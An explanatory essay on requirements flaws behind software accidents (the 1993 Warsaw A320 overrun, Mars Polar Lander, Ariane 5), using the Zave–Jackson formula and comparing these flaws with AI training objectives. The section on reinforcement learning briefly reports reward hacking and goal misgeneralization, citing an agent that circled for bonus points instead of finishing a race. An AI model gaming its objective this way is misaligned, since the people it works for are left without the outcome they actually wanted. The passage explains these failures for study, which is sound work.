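# Requirements flaws in software accidents and the comparison with AI objectives

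## Requirements, specifications and training objectives

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering that involves finding out what people need from a planned system, writing those needs down, and working out how software would have to behave to meet them. A requirements flaw occurs when engineers leave out a requirement, state it wrongly or ambiguously, or rely on a false belief about the world. In an implementation error, the requirements are right but the code departs from them. Safety engineers have long held that requirements flaws account for most accidents in which software plays a part, and Nancy Leveson, in a column for Communications of the ACM, attributes virtually all of them to such flaws.

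Machine-learning researchers have described two failures that resemble requirements flaws. The developers of a learning system choose a training objective, which is a score of some kind, rather than writing out the system's behaviour. A training procedure then adjusts the system until it scores well. In reward misspecification, the score favours conduct the developers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the score is right, but the system still learns to pursue something else. Deciding whether these are requirements flaws in another form takes a definition of the term that is precise enough to apply outside ordinary programming. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson supplied one in 1997.

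### Accident, hazard and failure

An accident is an event that causes a loss to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a system state that can lead to such a loss, such as two aircraft on converging courses. A failure occurs when a component or system cannot meet its requirements. A reliable system, meaning one that seldom fails, can still be unsafe. Many engineers treat reliable systems as safe, and Leveson's column criticizes this with the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting the land around it. If the plant's specification covers only output, the plant meets its specification and still does harm. A component can also fail without creating a hazard.

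Software cannot itself burn or explode. The harm comes from the physical equipment it sends signals to, so one can judge the safety of software only together with the system it controls. Leveson also observes that every controller, human or automatic, works from a model of the thing it controls, and that the most common cause of unsafe control is a mismatch between that model and the actual state. A flight computer whose data wrongly indicate a stall will issue commands that would be right in a stall but may endanger an aircraft that is flying normally.

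### The formula

Zave and Jackson's paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", distinguishes the machine, which the engineers will build, from the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the paper, sorts statements about the environment by grammatical mood. An indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine, or regardless of what the machine does. An optative statement describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it.

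A requirement, R, is an optative statement of what the customer wants to be true. A domain assumption, K (for knowledge), is an indicative statement of what the engineers take to be true of the world whether or not the machine is built. A specification, S, is optative like a requirement, but programmers must be able to implement it directly. Because a machine can respond only to what it can sense and bring about only what it can control, S may mention button presses, sensor readings and commands to motors, but nothing beyond the machine's sensors and controls. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) described a specification as a restricted form of requirement, from which an implementer can build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

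The three fit together in one line:

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be proved from those on its left. If the domain assumptions K are true and the machine behaves as the specification S demands, then the requirement must hold. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction, and an inconsistent pair would satisfy the formula without guaranteeing anything. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler call it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in their university lectures (*A reference model for requirements engineering*, 2023). Zave lists a criterion for when requirements engineering is complete among the results of her paper with Jackson.

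The example of a locked door in *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) shows why K is needed. The requirement is that only authorized people enter a building. A machine can't sense whether someone is authorized, but it can check a password, so the specification is to unlock the door when someone enters a valid one. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if managers issue passwords to authorized people, who remember them and keep them secret. These assumptions may hold well enough in an office, but in a care home whose residents forget and share their passwords, the same software meets the same specification and lets in unauthorized people.

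An error can enter at four places, and the door serves for all of them:

1. R is wrong, or part of it is missing. Nobody asked that the door open during a fire.
2. K is false, or the engineers overlooked an assumption on which they were relying. The residents share their passwords.
3. S does not bring about R, even with a true K. The specification tells the programmer when to unlock the door and never when to lock it again.
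4. The program does not satisfy S. The code accepts an empty password.

An error in R, K or S is a requirements flaw, and an error in the program is an implementation error. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University give a similar list but put wrong specifications and violated specifications under one entry. Keeping them separate is better for studying accidents, because the dispute about software's role in accidents is largely over how many accidents fall into each category.

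### The Warsaw landing, 14 September 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320, flight DLH 2904 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. The pilot in command and a passenger died, and 51 of the 70 people on board suffered serious injuries. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), which Peter Ladkin's group at the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed and put online.

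An A320 slows after landing with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. Reverse thrust in flight is extremely dangerous, so the designers kept the reversers locked until there were signs that the aircraft was on the ground, and they put a similar lock on the spoilers. The software could not detect this directly, so it used signals from the landing gear: whether a load of at least 6,300 kilograms had compressed the shock-absorbing strut on each main leg, and how fast the wheels were turning.

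| Device | Condition for use | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | Compression of both main struts, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both main legs | Fully raised at 15:33:59 |
| Thrust reversers | Compression of both main struts | Full reverse thrust at 15:34:02 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed above 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates | Working about four seconds after the second strut compressed |

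(The commission's narrative gives the threshold for the wheel brakes as 72 knots, and its description of the braking system gives the 80% rule.)

The right main leg touched the runway at 15:33:48, already 770 metres past the threshold. The nose wheel came down three seconds later, and a second after that the crew had the reverser levers at full. The reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The left strut did not compress until 15:33:57, nine seconds after the right leg touched down, and by then the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of a 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the far end at 72 knots and struck the embankment 90 metres beyond.

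The struts took so long to compress because the aircraft was fast and the pilot had banked it. An earlier flight had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, so the crew had added speed. They crossed the start of the runway at about 159 knots, where the recommended speed for that weight was 130, and banked to the right against a crosswind, so that one leg touched down before the other. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Clive Leyman (1996) modelled the landing from the official data and his own estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. He calculated that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 59, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, while the two struts together needed 12.6. He estimated that the lock would have held for about four seconds even with the wings level.

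Put into the formula, the case for the reversers looks like this:

- R: the crew can use reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the software unlocks the reversers if and only if the sensors signal compression of both main struts.
- K: the sensors signal compression of both main struts if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows directly from K and S, but K contains two claims. The first is that if both struts are compressed, the aircraft is on the runway. This was true at Warsaw, and it is what keeps the reversers from opening in the air. The second is that if the aircraft is on the runway, both struts are compressed. This was false for nine seconds, during which the crew did not have the reverse thrust that R requires. The program itself does not seem to have been at fault, since the commission found the aircraft serviceable and the recorded sequence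 of events matches the logic the commission described.

So the error was in K, although these statements of R, K and S are a reconstruction, because the commission published the braking logic without the reasoning that led Airbus to it. If the engineers had written K correctly, as "both struts compress once the aircraft has slowed enough for its weight to settle", R would not have followed from S and K, and a reviewer would have faulted the specification. "K was false" and "S was inadequate" can therefore describe the same gap, and the choice between them depends on what the engineers wrote down or, if they wrote nothing, on what an investigator supposes they believed. Either way, the fix has to be made in S or the equipment, because nobody can change how a wing produces lift. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later added logic that removes part of the lift at touchdown.

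He also quantified the true assumption, calculating that the lock would release properly at airspeeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots in windshear and Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left margins of eight and three knots. The flight crossed the threshold about 29 knots above the normal approach speed. Whoever wrote Lufthansa's manual had used up most of the margin allowed by an assumption in the braking logic, quite possibly without knowing about the assumption.

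Textbooks simplify the accident. In Easterbrook's version, the software enables reverse thrust when sensors on the wheels send pulses. The engineers assume that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway, and this assumption fails when the aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway. Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives much the same account, with the wheels aquaplaning (riding on a film of water without turning), and warns that it is simplified. According to the official report, wheel speed had no part in unlocking the reversers. It gave the spoilers a second way to deploy, which required fast-turning wheels on both main legs, so a dry runway would not have helped if the left wheels were still off the ground. Leyman holds that the aircraft would have stopped in time without aquaplaning, but he was working from a version of the logic in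 which one leg on the ground was enough. Water certainly weakened the braking once it began, but it is a much less certain explanation of the delay than the textbooks suggest. Both the textbook version and the official one place the error in K.

The commission named the crew's wrong decisions after they had heard about the windshear as the main cause, not the braking logic. It added that the design of the braking systems and the operations manual's limited information about how much runway a fast landing needs had affected what the crew did. The cockpit displays showed a tailwind during the approach, when the crew could still have broken off the landing, and at touchdown it was about 18 knots against a limit of 10. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn, the tower's wind data were out of date, and the published airport information did not describe the embankment. When Leyman changed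 one factor at a time, the aircraft stopped in about 2,745 metres with immediate braking, and in about 2,700 metres with an approach no more than 20 knots over the reference speed. He took the runway to be 2,830 metres long, so either change would have been just enough. He thought it was not useful to look for a single cause. The formula shows where the software's contribution came from, but not how much it mattered compared with the crew's.

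### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether software meets its specification. Validation checks whether software that meets the specification gives people what they need. The Warsaw software would have passed verification. A tester who simulated one compressed strut and found the reversers locked would have recorded a success, because the specification required them to be locked in that case.

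Easterbrook splits the two checks into four questions, one for each place where an error can enter. They are whether the program satisfies S, whether S and K together yield R, whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have found and understood all the relevant properties of the domain. He counts the second question as verification because, once someone has written all three statements precisely, the answer is a matter of logic that a computer could in principle work out. A narrower usage limits verification to checking the program against S and calls everything else validation. This usage is more useful for discussing accidents because it assigns implementation errors to verification and requirements flaws to validation.

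Validation is harder than verification because engineers must judge whether their assumptions about the world are true, and two competent people may disagree. Whether a program meets a precise specification does not depend on anyone's opinion, though testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. More testing of the program cannot settle whether an assumption about the world is true. Neither can formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, because a proof can show only that two formal descriptions agree. Easterbrook points out that one can always imagine another way for an assumption to fail, such as mice stowing away in the wheel bay and running on the wheels in flight, so engineers have to decide which possibilities are likely or serious enough to design for.

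Daniel Jackson recommends that engineers state the critical property in terms of the world, such as "on the ground", rather than in terms of a signal. Their argument then has to include the assumption that the signal matches the fact, and someone may question it. He suggests that this might have exposed the flaw in the A320's logic, though a reviewer would still have had to think of an aircraft landing almost 30 knots too fast, on one leg, with a strong tailwind.

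### Training by reward and by human ratings

Programmers do not write the behaviour of a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, line by line. The model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The resulting system continues text fluently but does not yet answer questions well or complete tasks.

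Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes after that and runs in a loop. The model receives a task x and produces an answer y, with some randomness, so that the same task can draw different answers. A scoring rule turns the answer into a number, the reward r(x, y). An algorithm then changes the parameters slightly, so that answers that scored better than usual become more probable and the others less so. The loop repeats a great many times. In symbols, the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to increase

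J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

which is the average reward over the tasks x and the answers y that the model gives when its parameters are θ. J contains no description of a good answer. Everything the developers want has to reach the model through r.

For some tasks a short program can compute r, such as the points in a game or the number of tests that a piece of code passes. Nobody knows how to write a program that measures helpfulness, so developers turn to people. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number. They usually assume that the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

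P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores 1 point higher, about 73% of raters would choose it, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88% would. The reward model can then score answers that no person has looked at, and its score serves as r in the loop. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers commonly subtract a penalty when the model moves far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones the raters saw. The final r estimates what raters prefer, which is only evidence of what users need.

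A training objective is misspecified if it scores some unwanted behaviour above the wanted behaviour, so that people want y₁ rather than y₂ but r(x, y₂) is greater than r(x, y₁). Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well on such an objective without doing what the designers wanted. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the trained system competently pursues a different goal in new situations. An agent in the video game CoinRun, for example, had learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to fetch the coin. A system that simply breaks down on unfamiliar input is not an example of this, because it has not acquired a different goal.

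Zave and Jackson devised their formula for programs that people write to meet a specification. R and K carry over to machine learning fairly easily, since developers want something to be true in the world (R) and believe that a high score will go along with it (K). S and the program fit less well. An objective scores behaviour after it occurs and leaves the training procedure to find that behaviour, and nobody writes the resulting model, so there is no programmer who could have misread an instruction. We can still ask of a spacecraft, a rocket, a robotaxi or a chatbot whether the error entered in R, K, S or the program.

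## Mars Polar Lander, 1999: a requirement missing from the software

The statements of R, S and K for the Warsaw landing are a reconstruction, but the loss of Mars Polar Lander is better documented. Investigators printed the spacecraft's requirements for sensing touchdown beside the software requirements that engineers had derived from them, and the software requirements are missing one sentence.

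NASA launched the lander in January 1999 to study climate and water near the south pole of Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the main contractor. On 3 December 1999 the spacecraft turned into position to enter the atmosphere. This pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped, as planned. Touchdown was due 12 minutes later. Nobody heard from the lander again, or from the two small probes, called Deep Space 2, that had travelled on the same carrier.

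A review board appointed by JPL published its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a later part of the same document, gives the fullest account of the software. The board had no measurements from the descent because the project, to save money, had paid only for things that directly helped the spacecraft to land, which excluded sending data home on the way down. The board therefore worked from design documents, code and tests on the ground.

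### The false signal

The lander was to unfold its three legs at a height of about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over, so the software shut them down as soon as any leg's sensor signalled contact.

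The sensors also tended to give a false signal when the legs sprang open. In tests it lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two touchdown readings in a row to mean that the leg was on the ground. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never count as a touchdown, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For lengths in between, the result depended on when the readings fell. If the timing was random, a 16-millisecond signal had about a 60% chance of covering two readings.

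When a sensor gave two touchdown readings in a row, the software set a flag for that leg to "true". It could not act on the flag until the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres above the ground, but it never reset the flag to "false".

| Stage of the descent | Sensor | Stored flag | Shutdown allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs open | Off | False | No |
| Legs open, about 1,500 m | On for some milliseconds | True | No |
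| From then until 40 m | Off | True | No |
| Radar detects 40 m | Off, so the software rates it healthy | True | Yes, and the engines stop |

The health rating in the last row was a safeguard against a sensor stuck in the "on" position. At 40 metres the software checked whether each sensor was signalling touchdown, and disregarded any that was. By then about a minute had passed since the legs opened. The sensor that had given the false signal had stopped signalling, so it passed the check, and the software went on to use the flag it had set earlier.

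The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when its engines stopped. A 40-metre fall from that speed in Martian gravity takes a little over two seconds and ends at about 21.5 metres per second. JPL's board put the impact speed at 22 metres per second in one place and 20 in another. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second. Engineers on the next lander, intended for 2001, corrected the program by adding one line that resets the flag before each check of the readings.

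### How the sentence dropped out

Engineers on large projects write requirements at several levels. They state what the whole system must do, then translate each system requirement into requirements for the components that must fulfill it, a process called flow-down. Flow-down succeeds if the component requirements, together with true assumptions about the world, guarantee the system requirement. This is the same condition as K, S ⊢ R, with S divided among several teams.

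In September 1996 the project changed the system requirements for touchdown sensing. The change contained three numbered requirements, the first with two separate instructions. They are paraphrased below, beside the matching entries in the specification the programmers worked from.

| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry, to keep the processor's load constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing, whether or not touchdown events are enabled |
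| 1, continued. Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface | No entry |
| 2. Test each sensor with two successive readings before using its data, and leave out any that appears to have failed | On enabling touchdown events, mark a sensor as bad if it reads "touchdown" twice in a row |
| 3. Base the decision on two successive touchdown readings from a single sensor | Generate the landing event from two successive touchdown readings by any good sensor |

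Under the 1996 text, use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later changed to 40 metres. According to JPL's board, the software document included every other requirement in the change.

The software document kept part of the 40-metre rule, since it mentioned enabling touchdown events, and the program withheld the shutdown command until that height. But the document omitted the rule that readings from higher up must not count towards the decision, so a programmer could meet every software requirement in the table and still store a reading at 1,500 metres for use at 40.

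The original sentence was also weak. It was meant to protect against failed sensors and possible false signals but did not state that purpose, and "use" could mean either acting on a reading or merely recording it. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson's 2004 study of five losses, treated the missing rationale as a separate fault, because a designer or reviewer who knew the reason for the rule might have noticed that it was missing from the software. Leveson added that industry standards often forbid requirements about what software must not do, although most safety requirements are best stated that way.

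The other instruction in the first requirement made the error possible. Sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the engineers had the software start reading the sensors before entry. If sampling had begun at 40 metres, there would have been no reading to store when the legs opened. Each instruction was sensible, and the early sampling was safe as long as the software also followed the 40-metre rule.

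### Why the tests missed it

Engineers tested how the legs opened on 16 June 1997, and the results showed the false signal. On 30 June the software team held its walkthrough of the touchdown code, going through it step by step to look for mistakes. The engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and nobody present knew about the signal.

The programmers then tested units of code against the software requirements. No requirement dealt with early readings, so no test did either. They did test a sensor stuck permanently on. The software marked it as bad and shut the engines down correctly when the other sensors detected touchdown, which gave the engineers some confidence in the logic. According to the entry on the loss in NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software specification nor any of the test plans required checking that the system could withstand brief false signals.

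The best opportunity to find the flaw came on 4 June 1998, when engineers opened the legs of the spacecraft itself with the touchdown software running. The sensors had been wired wrongly because of a mistake in a wiring drawing, so no signal got through. The technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads and the software detected nothing. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and the software detected it. But they did not open the legs again, and JPL's board thought that doing so might have exposed the flaw.

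After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL brought together more than 50 senior engineers to work out how the landing might fail. They considered a premature touchdown signal, but were satisfied after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing. The publicly known worry was about the descent engines. Tim Furniss, an aerospace journalist, reported that temperatures as low as −20°C could affect them, a problem that the project dealt with before entry.

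An engineer found the flaw by accident while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed a touchdown-simulation button too early, released it when he realized his mistake, and was surprised when the engine shutdown still came prematurely.

### Where the error entered

The requirement (R) for this part of the landing is that the engines stop when the lander touches down and not before. The specification (S) is that, once the lander is within 40 metres of the surface, the software stops the engines if any sensor it has not marked as bad has given two touchdown readings in a row. For S to guarantee R, the domain assumption (K) would have to be that a working sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row only when its leg is on the ground.

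This K was false, and engineers on the project had evidence that it was. This is the main difference from Warsaw, where the assumption failed only in an unusual landing and nobody may have thought of it. The leg tests had shown that a working sensor may also signal touchdown for a moment when the legs open. If we replace K with this finding, S no longer implies R. Restoring the dropped sentence to S, and taking "use" to include storing a reading, makes the argument valid again, because the false signal ends long before the lander reaches 40 metres. The program met S, but S did not ensure R, so the error was a requirements flaw.

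The board's own wording is less consistent. Its summary table says that the software "was not properly implemented", which sounds like an implementation error. Whether the program was wrong depends on which document is taken as the specification. It violated the 1996 system requirements by using readings from above 40 metres, but it did not violate the document that the programmers had. That document seems the fairer standard for judging whether they departed from their instructions. However, the finding that the program complied with it rests on a short extract, which Leveson cautioned may be misleading.

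One can accept this and still fault the programming, since a careful programmer might have cleared an old flag before relying on it. A second panel, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reported to the head of NASA, gave inadequate software design and systems testing as the underlying cause. Thomas (2014), by contrast, wrote in his lecture slides that the software "responded as it was required to". He also wrote that the legs opened at 40 metres. The example no longer makes its point if they opened at that height, because the 40-metre rule would have given little protection against a signal that arrived at 40 metres.

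### How sure the board was

The board considered 33 ways the lander might have failed and classed seven as plausible, meaning only that it could not rule them out on the evidence of design, tests or flight. It had "little doubt" that premature engine shutdown was the probable cause, but acknowledged that no flight data supported this.

Its confidence came from tests after the loss. Engineers twice opened the legs of the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those on Mars. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. A signal from one leg is enough to trigger the shutdown, and the engineers concluded from the data that one leg would have done so in the first test and two in the second.

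This is strong evidence that the software would have destroyed a lander that reached 40 metres in working order. Young told a House committee that shutdown was almost certain if the lander had reached its powered descent (*Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). Harwood, reporting for CBS News, quoted an official as saying, "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us."

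Whether everything else worked is much less certain. A micrometeoroid could have damaged the heat shield, or shifting propellant could have thrown the lander out of control, and either might have ended the mission before the software flaw could take effect. A fault in the lander's touchdown software also cannot explain why the two probes were silent. Rough or sloping ground could account for all three losses, and so could a failure of the lander to separate from the carrier, though the board thought this unlikely. The uncertainty matters more for the history of the mission than for classifying the error, because the software was flawed whether or not the flaw caused the loss.

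### Cause or symptom

JPL had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, itself a cheap planetary mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* reported an independent panel's estimate that the failed missions were underfunded by about 30%. JPL's board described the effects on staffing. A JPL team of about ten oversaw the contractor. Much of the contractor's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person each. The flight system manager chaired all the subsystem reviews himself, although the usual practice was to bring in an expert from outside the project.

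The board concluded that communication between groups had broken down and that people had too little time to consider the unintended effects of daily decisions. The touchdown logic fits this description. The mechanical engineers knew about the false signal and the software engineers knew how the program would treat one, but it seems that neither group told the other. The board wrote only that this may have happened. It also pointed out that a systems engineer who heard about the signal might have considered the problem solved, because the system requirements contained the 40-metre rule. The rule was missing from the software requirements.

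According to CBS News' *Houston, We Have A Problem*, the independent panel traced the loss to NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" policy of flying more missions for less money. On this view, the missing requirement was a symptom of that policy. The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter supports this view, since the same project, with the same thin oversight, lost it to a different error, a mix-up between English and metric units in ground software. But Pathfinder had landed safely on a small budget, and a requirement can be omitted on a well-funded project too. The board did not establish why this one was omitted.

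I think the two explanations are compatible. The missing requirement explains why the software would have stopped the engines. Overwork, thin oversight and poor communication help to explain why a walkthrough, a system test and a panel of 50 engineers all failed to catch the error, and they would have left other errors in place too. The board addressed both in its recommendations. It wanted engineers to document the characteristics of every hardware signal that feeds a software decision, and to include them in the system requirements. It also wanted the engineers responsible for a piece of equipment to attend walkthroughs of the software that uses it, and project teams to repeat any test spoiled by a wiring or configuration error.

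## Ariane 5 Flight 501, 1996: one accident classified in different ways

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight and left far more evidence than Mars Polar Lander did. Investigators had the telemetry, the source code and the two failed computers, recovered near the launch pad, and a simulation using data from the flight reproduced the failure. Specialists working from the same official report largely agree on what happened, but they have variously blamed requirements, design, programming, testing and management.

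Ariane 5, the successor to Ariane 4, took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimated that the failure cost about 370 million dollars and delayed the programme by a year. Lions (1996) wrote the official account, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, for an independent inquiry board that he chaired.

### From lift-off to break-up

Ariane 5 measured its attitude (the direction it was pointing) and its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer. The rocket's main computer used the unit's data to swivel the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The rocket had two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the main computer would switch to if it detected that the active unit had failed.

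The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its alignment function worked out before launch which way was down and which way was north, assuming that the rocket was standing still at a known position. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before the launch sequence reached zero, and the function kept running for 50 seconds after that. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier, in case someone halted the countdown in its last seconds. A normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, and a team that could skip it might still launch within a short window. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989.

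Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. The board presumed this was because people were reluctant to change something that worked well on Ariane 4. The feature therefore kept running in flight, where it treated the rocket's movement as sensor error.

One of its results was BH (horizontal bias), a number used to check the precision of the alignment, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so BH became too large for the 16-bit format. The board did not publish the value BH reached.

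A conversion that cannot be completed raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. Programmers can write a handler, code that deals with the exception and lets the program continue, but this conversion had none. The system specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure to the main computer, saving a record of it in memory and shutting down its processor.

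| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, and the 50 seconds of continued alignment begin |
| About 7 | Lift-off, after which the alignment function serves no purpose |
| 36.7 | The conversion of BH fails in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The same conversion fails in the active unit, which shuts down and sends diagnostic data |
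| Immediately afterwards | The main computer reads the diagnostic data as flight data and swings the nozzles as far as they will go |
| 39 | The rocket is flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, which tears the boosters from the main stage and triggers self-destruction |

The nozzles were correcting a deviation that had not occurred. The alignment function would have switched off 47 seconds after the ignition command, about ten seconds after it stopped both computers.

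### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers analysed every operation that might raise an exception, including conversions, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this, but the source code contained no reference to a justification, and the board thought that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

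Even for Ariane 4, the engineers may have reached a true conclusion without much evidence for it. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, held that the analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory, and the board agreed that BH could not have exceeded the limit on that rocket. But the board also found that nobody had analysed or fully understood what values BH might take when the function ran after lift-off.

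For Ariane 5 the conclusion was false, and existing information would have shown this. The board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. It also found that the partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. In her study of spacecraft accidents, Leveson called this a very strange decision and noted that the board gave no reason for it.

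No test took the inertial reference unit through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The supplier could have done this on the ground with simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation, and the board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. The project had also planned to use real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the simulator could not match the units' precision and partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. The board accepted the technical reasons but saw a definite risk in assuming that those tests or the unit's record on Ariane 4 had validated it.

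### The case for a requirements error

Ladkin (1998) argued that the accident was "more properly classified as a requirements error rather than a programming error". He was reconstructing an argument by Ken Garlington, an engineer who had worked on control systems for Lockheed aircraft. Programmers wrote the code to meet Ariane 4's requirements, which included a limit on the range of BH. Nobody carried that limit over into Ariane 5's requirements, although it conflicted with the flight path they described. On this view, the remedy is a better requirements process, including tests of the integrated system, and a different programming language would have helped little.

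The board's evidence supports this well. The board said that nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5 conditions mainly because the requirements left out the trajectory data. Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, noted that Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function after lift-off, so no requirement covered it and the testers, who worked from requirements, had no reason to test it. Including the trajectory data or switching off the function at lift-off would probably have saved the rocket, and the board's first recommendation was to switch it off immediately after lift-off.

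Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, rejected the board's view that the software's specification and design were at fault. He placed the faults earlier, in system engineering, where engineers translate a client's needs into a complete specification for each component. He argued that these engineers should have listed every quantity that the software shared with the outside world, such as horizontal velocity, along with the variables that depended on it. Because they had not, he said, they chose too small a format for BH. He thought that software engineers could not be expected to guess such things and that it was inappropriate to blame them. One weakness of his account is that he wrote that the unit sent BH to the main computer, where it determined the nozzle commands, while the board described BH as an internal result of the alignment function. This discrepancy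 does not affect his argument about the missing list, but it does affect what an exception handler could safely have done.

Leveson's verdict is close to Ladkin's, but her reasoning is different. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* classes Ariane 5 as a system accident, in which components meet their specified requirements but interact in a way that causes a loss. She judges safety only for a whole system, so a component that is safe in one system may be unsafe in another. On this view, the conversion was safe on Ariane 4 and became unsafe on Ariane 5, although the code had not changed. Its successful flights on the old rocket were therefore not evidence that it would be safe on the new one. Leveson thinks reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers had a different system and environment in mind. She would allow reuse, but only with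 a safety analysis for each new setting.

### The case for a design or programming error

The board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software". The design error was leaving the conversion unprotected, and the specification error was the shutdown rule. The board concluded that the overflow alone did not destroy the rocket and that the decision to stop the processor was fatal. A unit cannot restart in flight because the rocket's attitude is too difficult to recalculate once the processor has stopped.

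The rule made sense for random hardware faults, because if a component in one unit breaks, the other unit is probably healthy. But two units running the same program on nearly the same data will produce the same software error at nearly the same time, so the backup gave no protection. The board criticized a general attitude in the programme that software was correct until shown to be faulty, and favoured the opposite presumption.

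Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* puts the most weight on the code. Her dataset, which NASA published in 2023, places the Ariane error in the code or logic and labels it a matter of computer science or poor programming. This is defensible if one looks only at the operation that failed. Converting a number into a format too small to hold it is a textbook mistake, and the programmers knew about the danger and had guarded four similar conversions in the same part of the program. Prokop says she classified errors by how they showed themselves, whatever their root cause, so her classification contradicts Ladkin's less directly than it seems to.

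Prokop's entry for "missing code" is harder to defend. She considered whether added code could have prevented the problem and answered no for Ariane 5, although a guard on the conversion would have been added code. She answered yes for Mars Polar Lander, which engineers could have saved by adding one line to reset a flag. One could argue that the best remedy for Ariane was to remove a function, but her question was only whether added code could have prevented the problem.

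### What a handler would have had to do

Several critics thought that better programming would have been enough. Jézéquel and Meyer pointed out that the programmers could have caught the exception in Ada, but they classified the error as one of reuse rather than programming. They proposed that each reusable module should carry a "contract", a precise statement of the conditions under which it works. If the conversion had come with a stated limit on BH, anyone reusing it in a new rocket would have had to check that limit. Leveson, despite her emphasis on the whole system, also criticized the lack of simple range checks.

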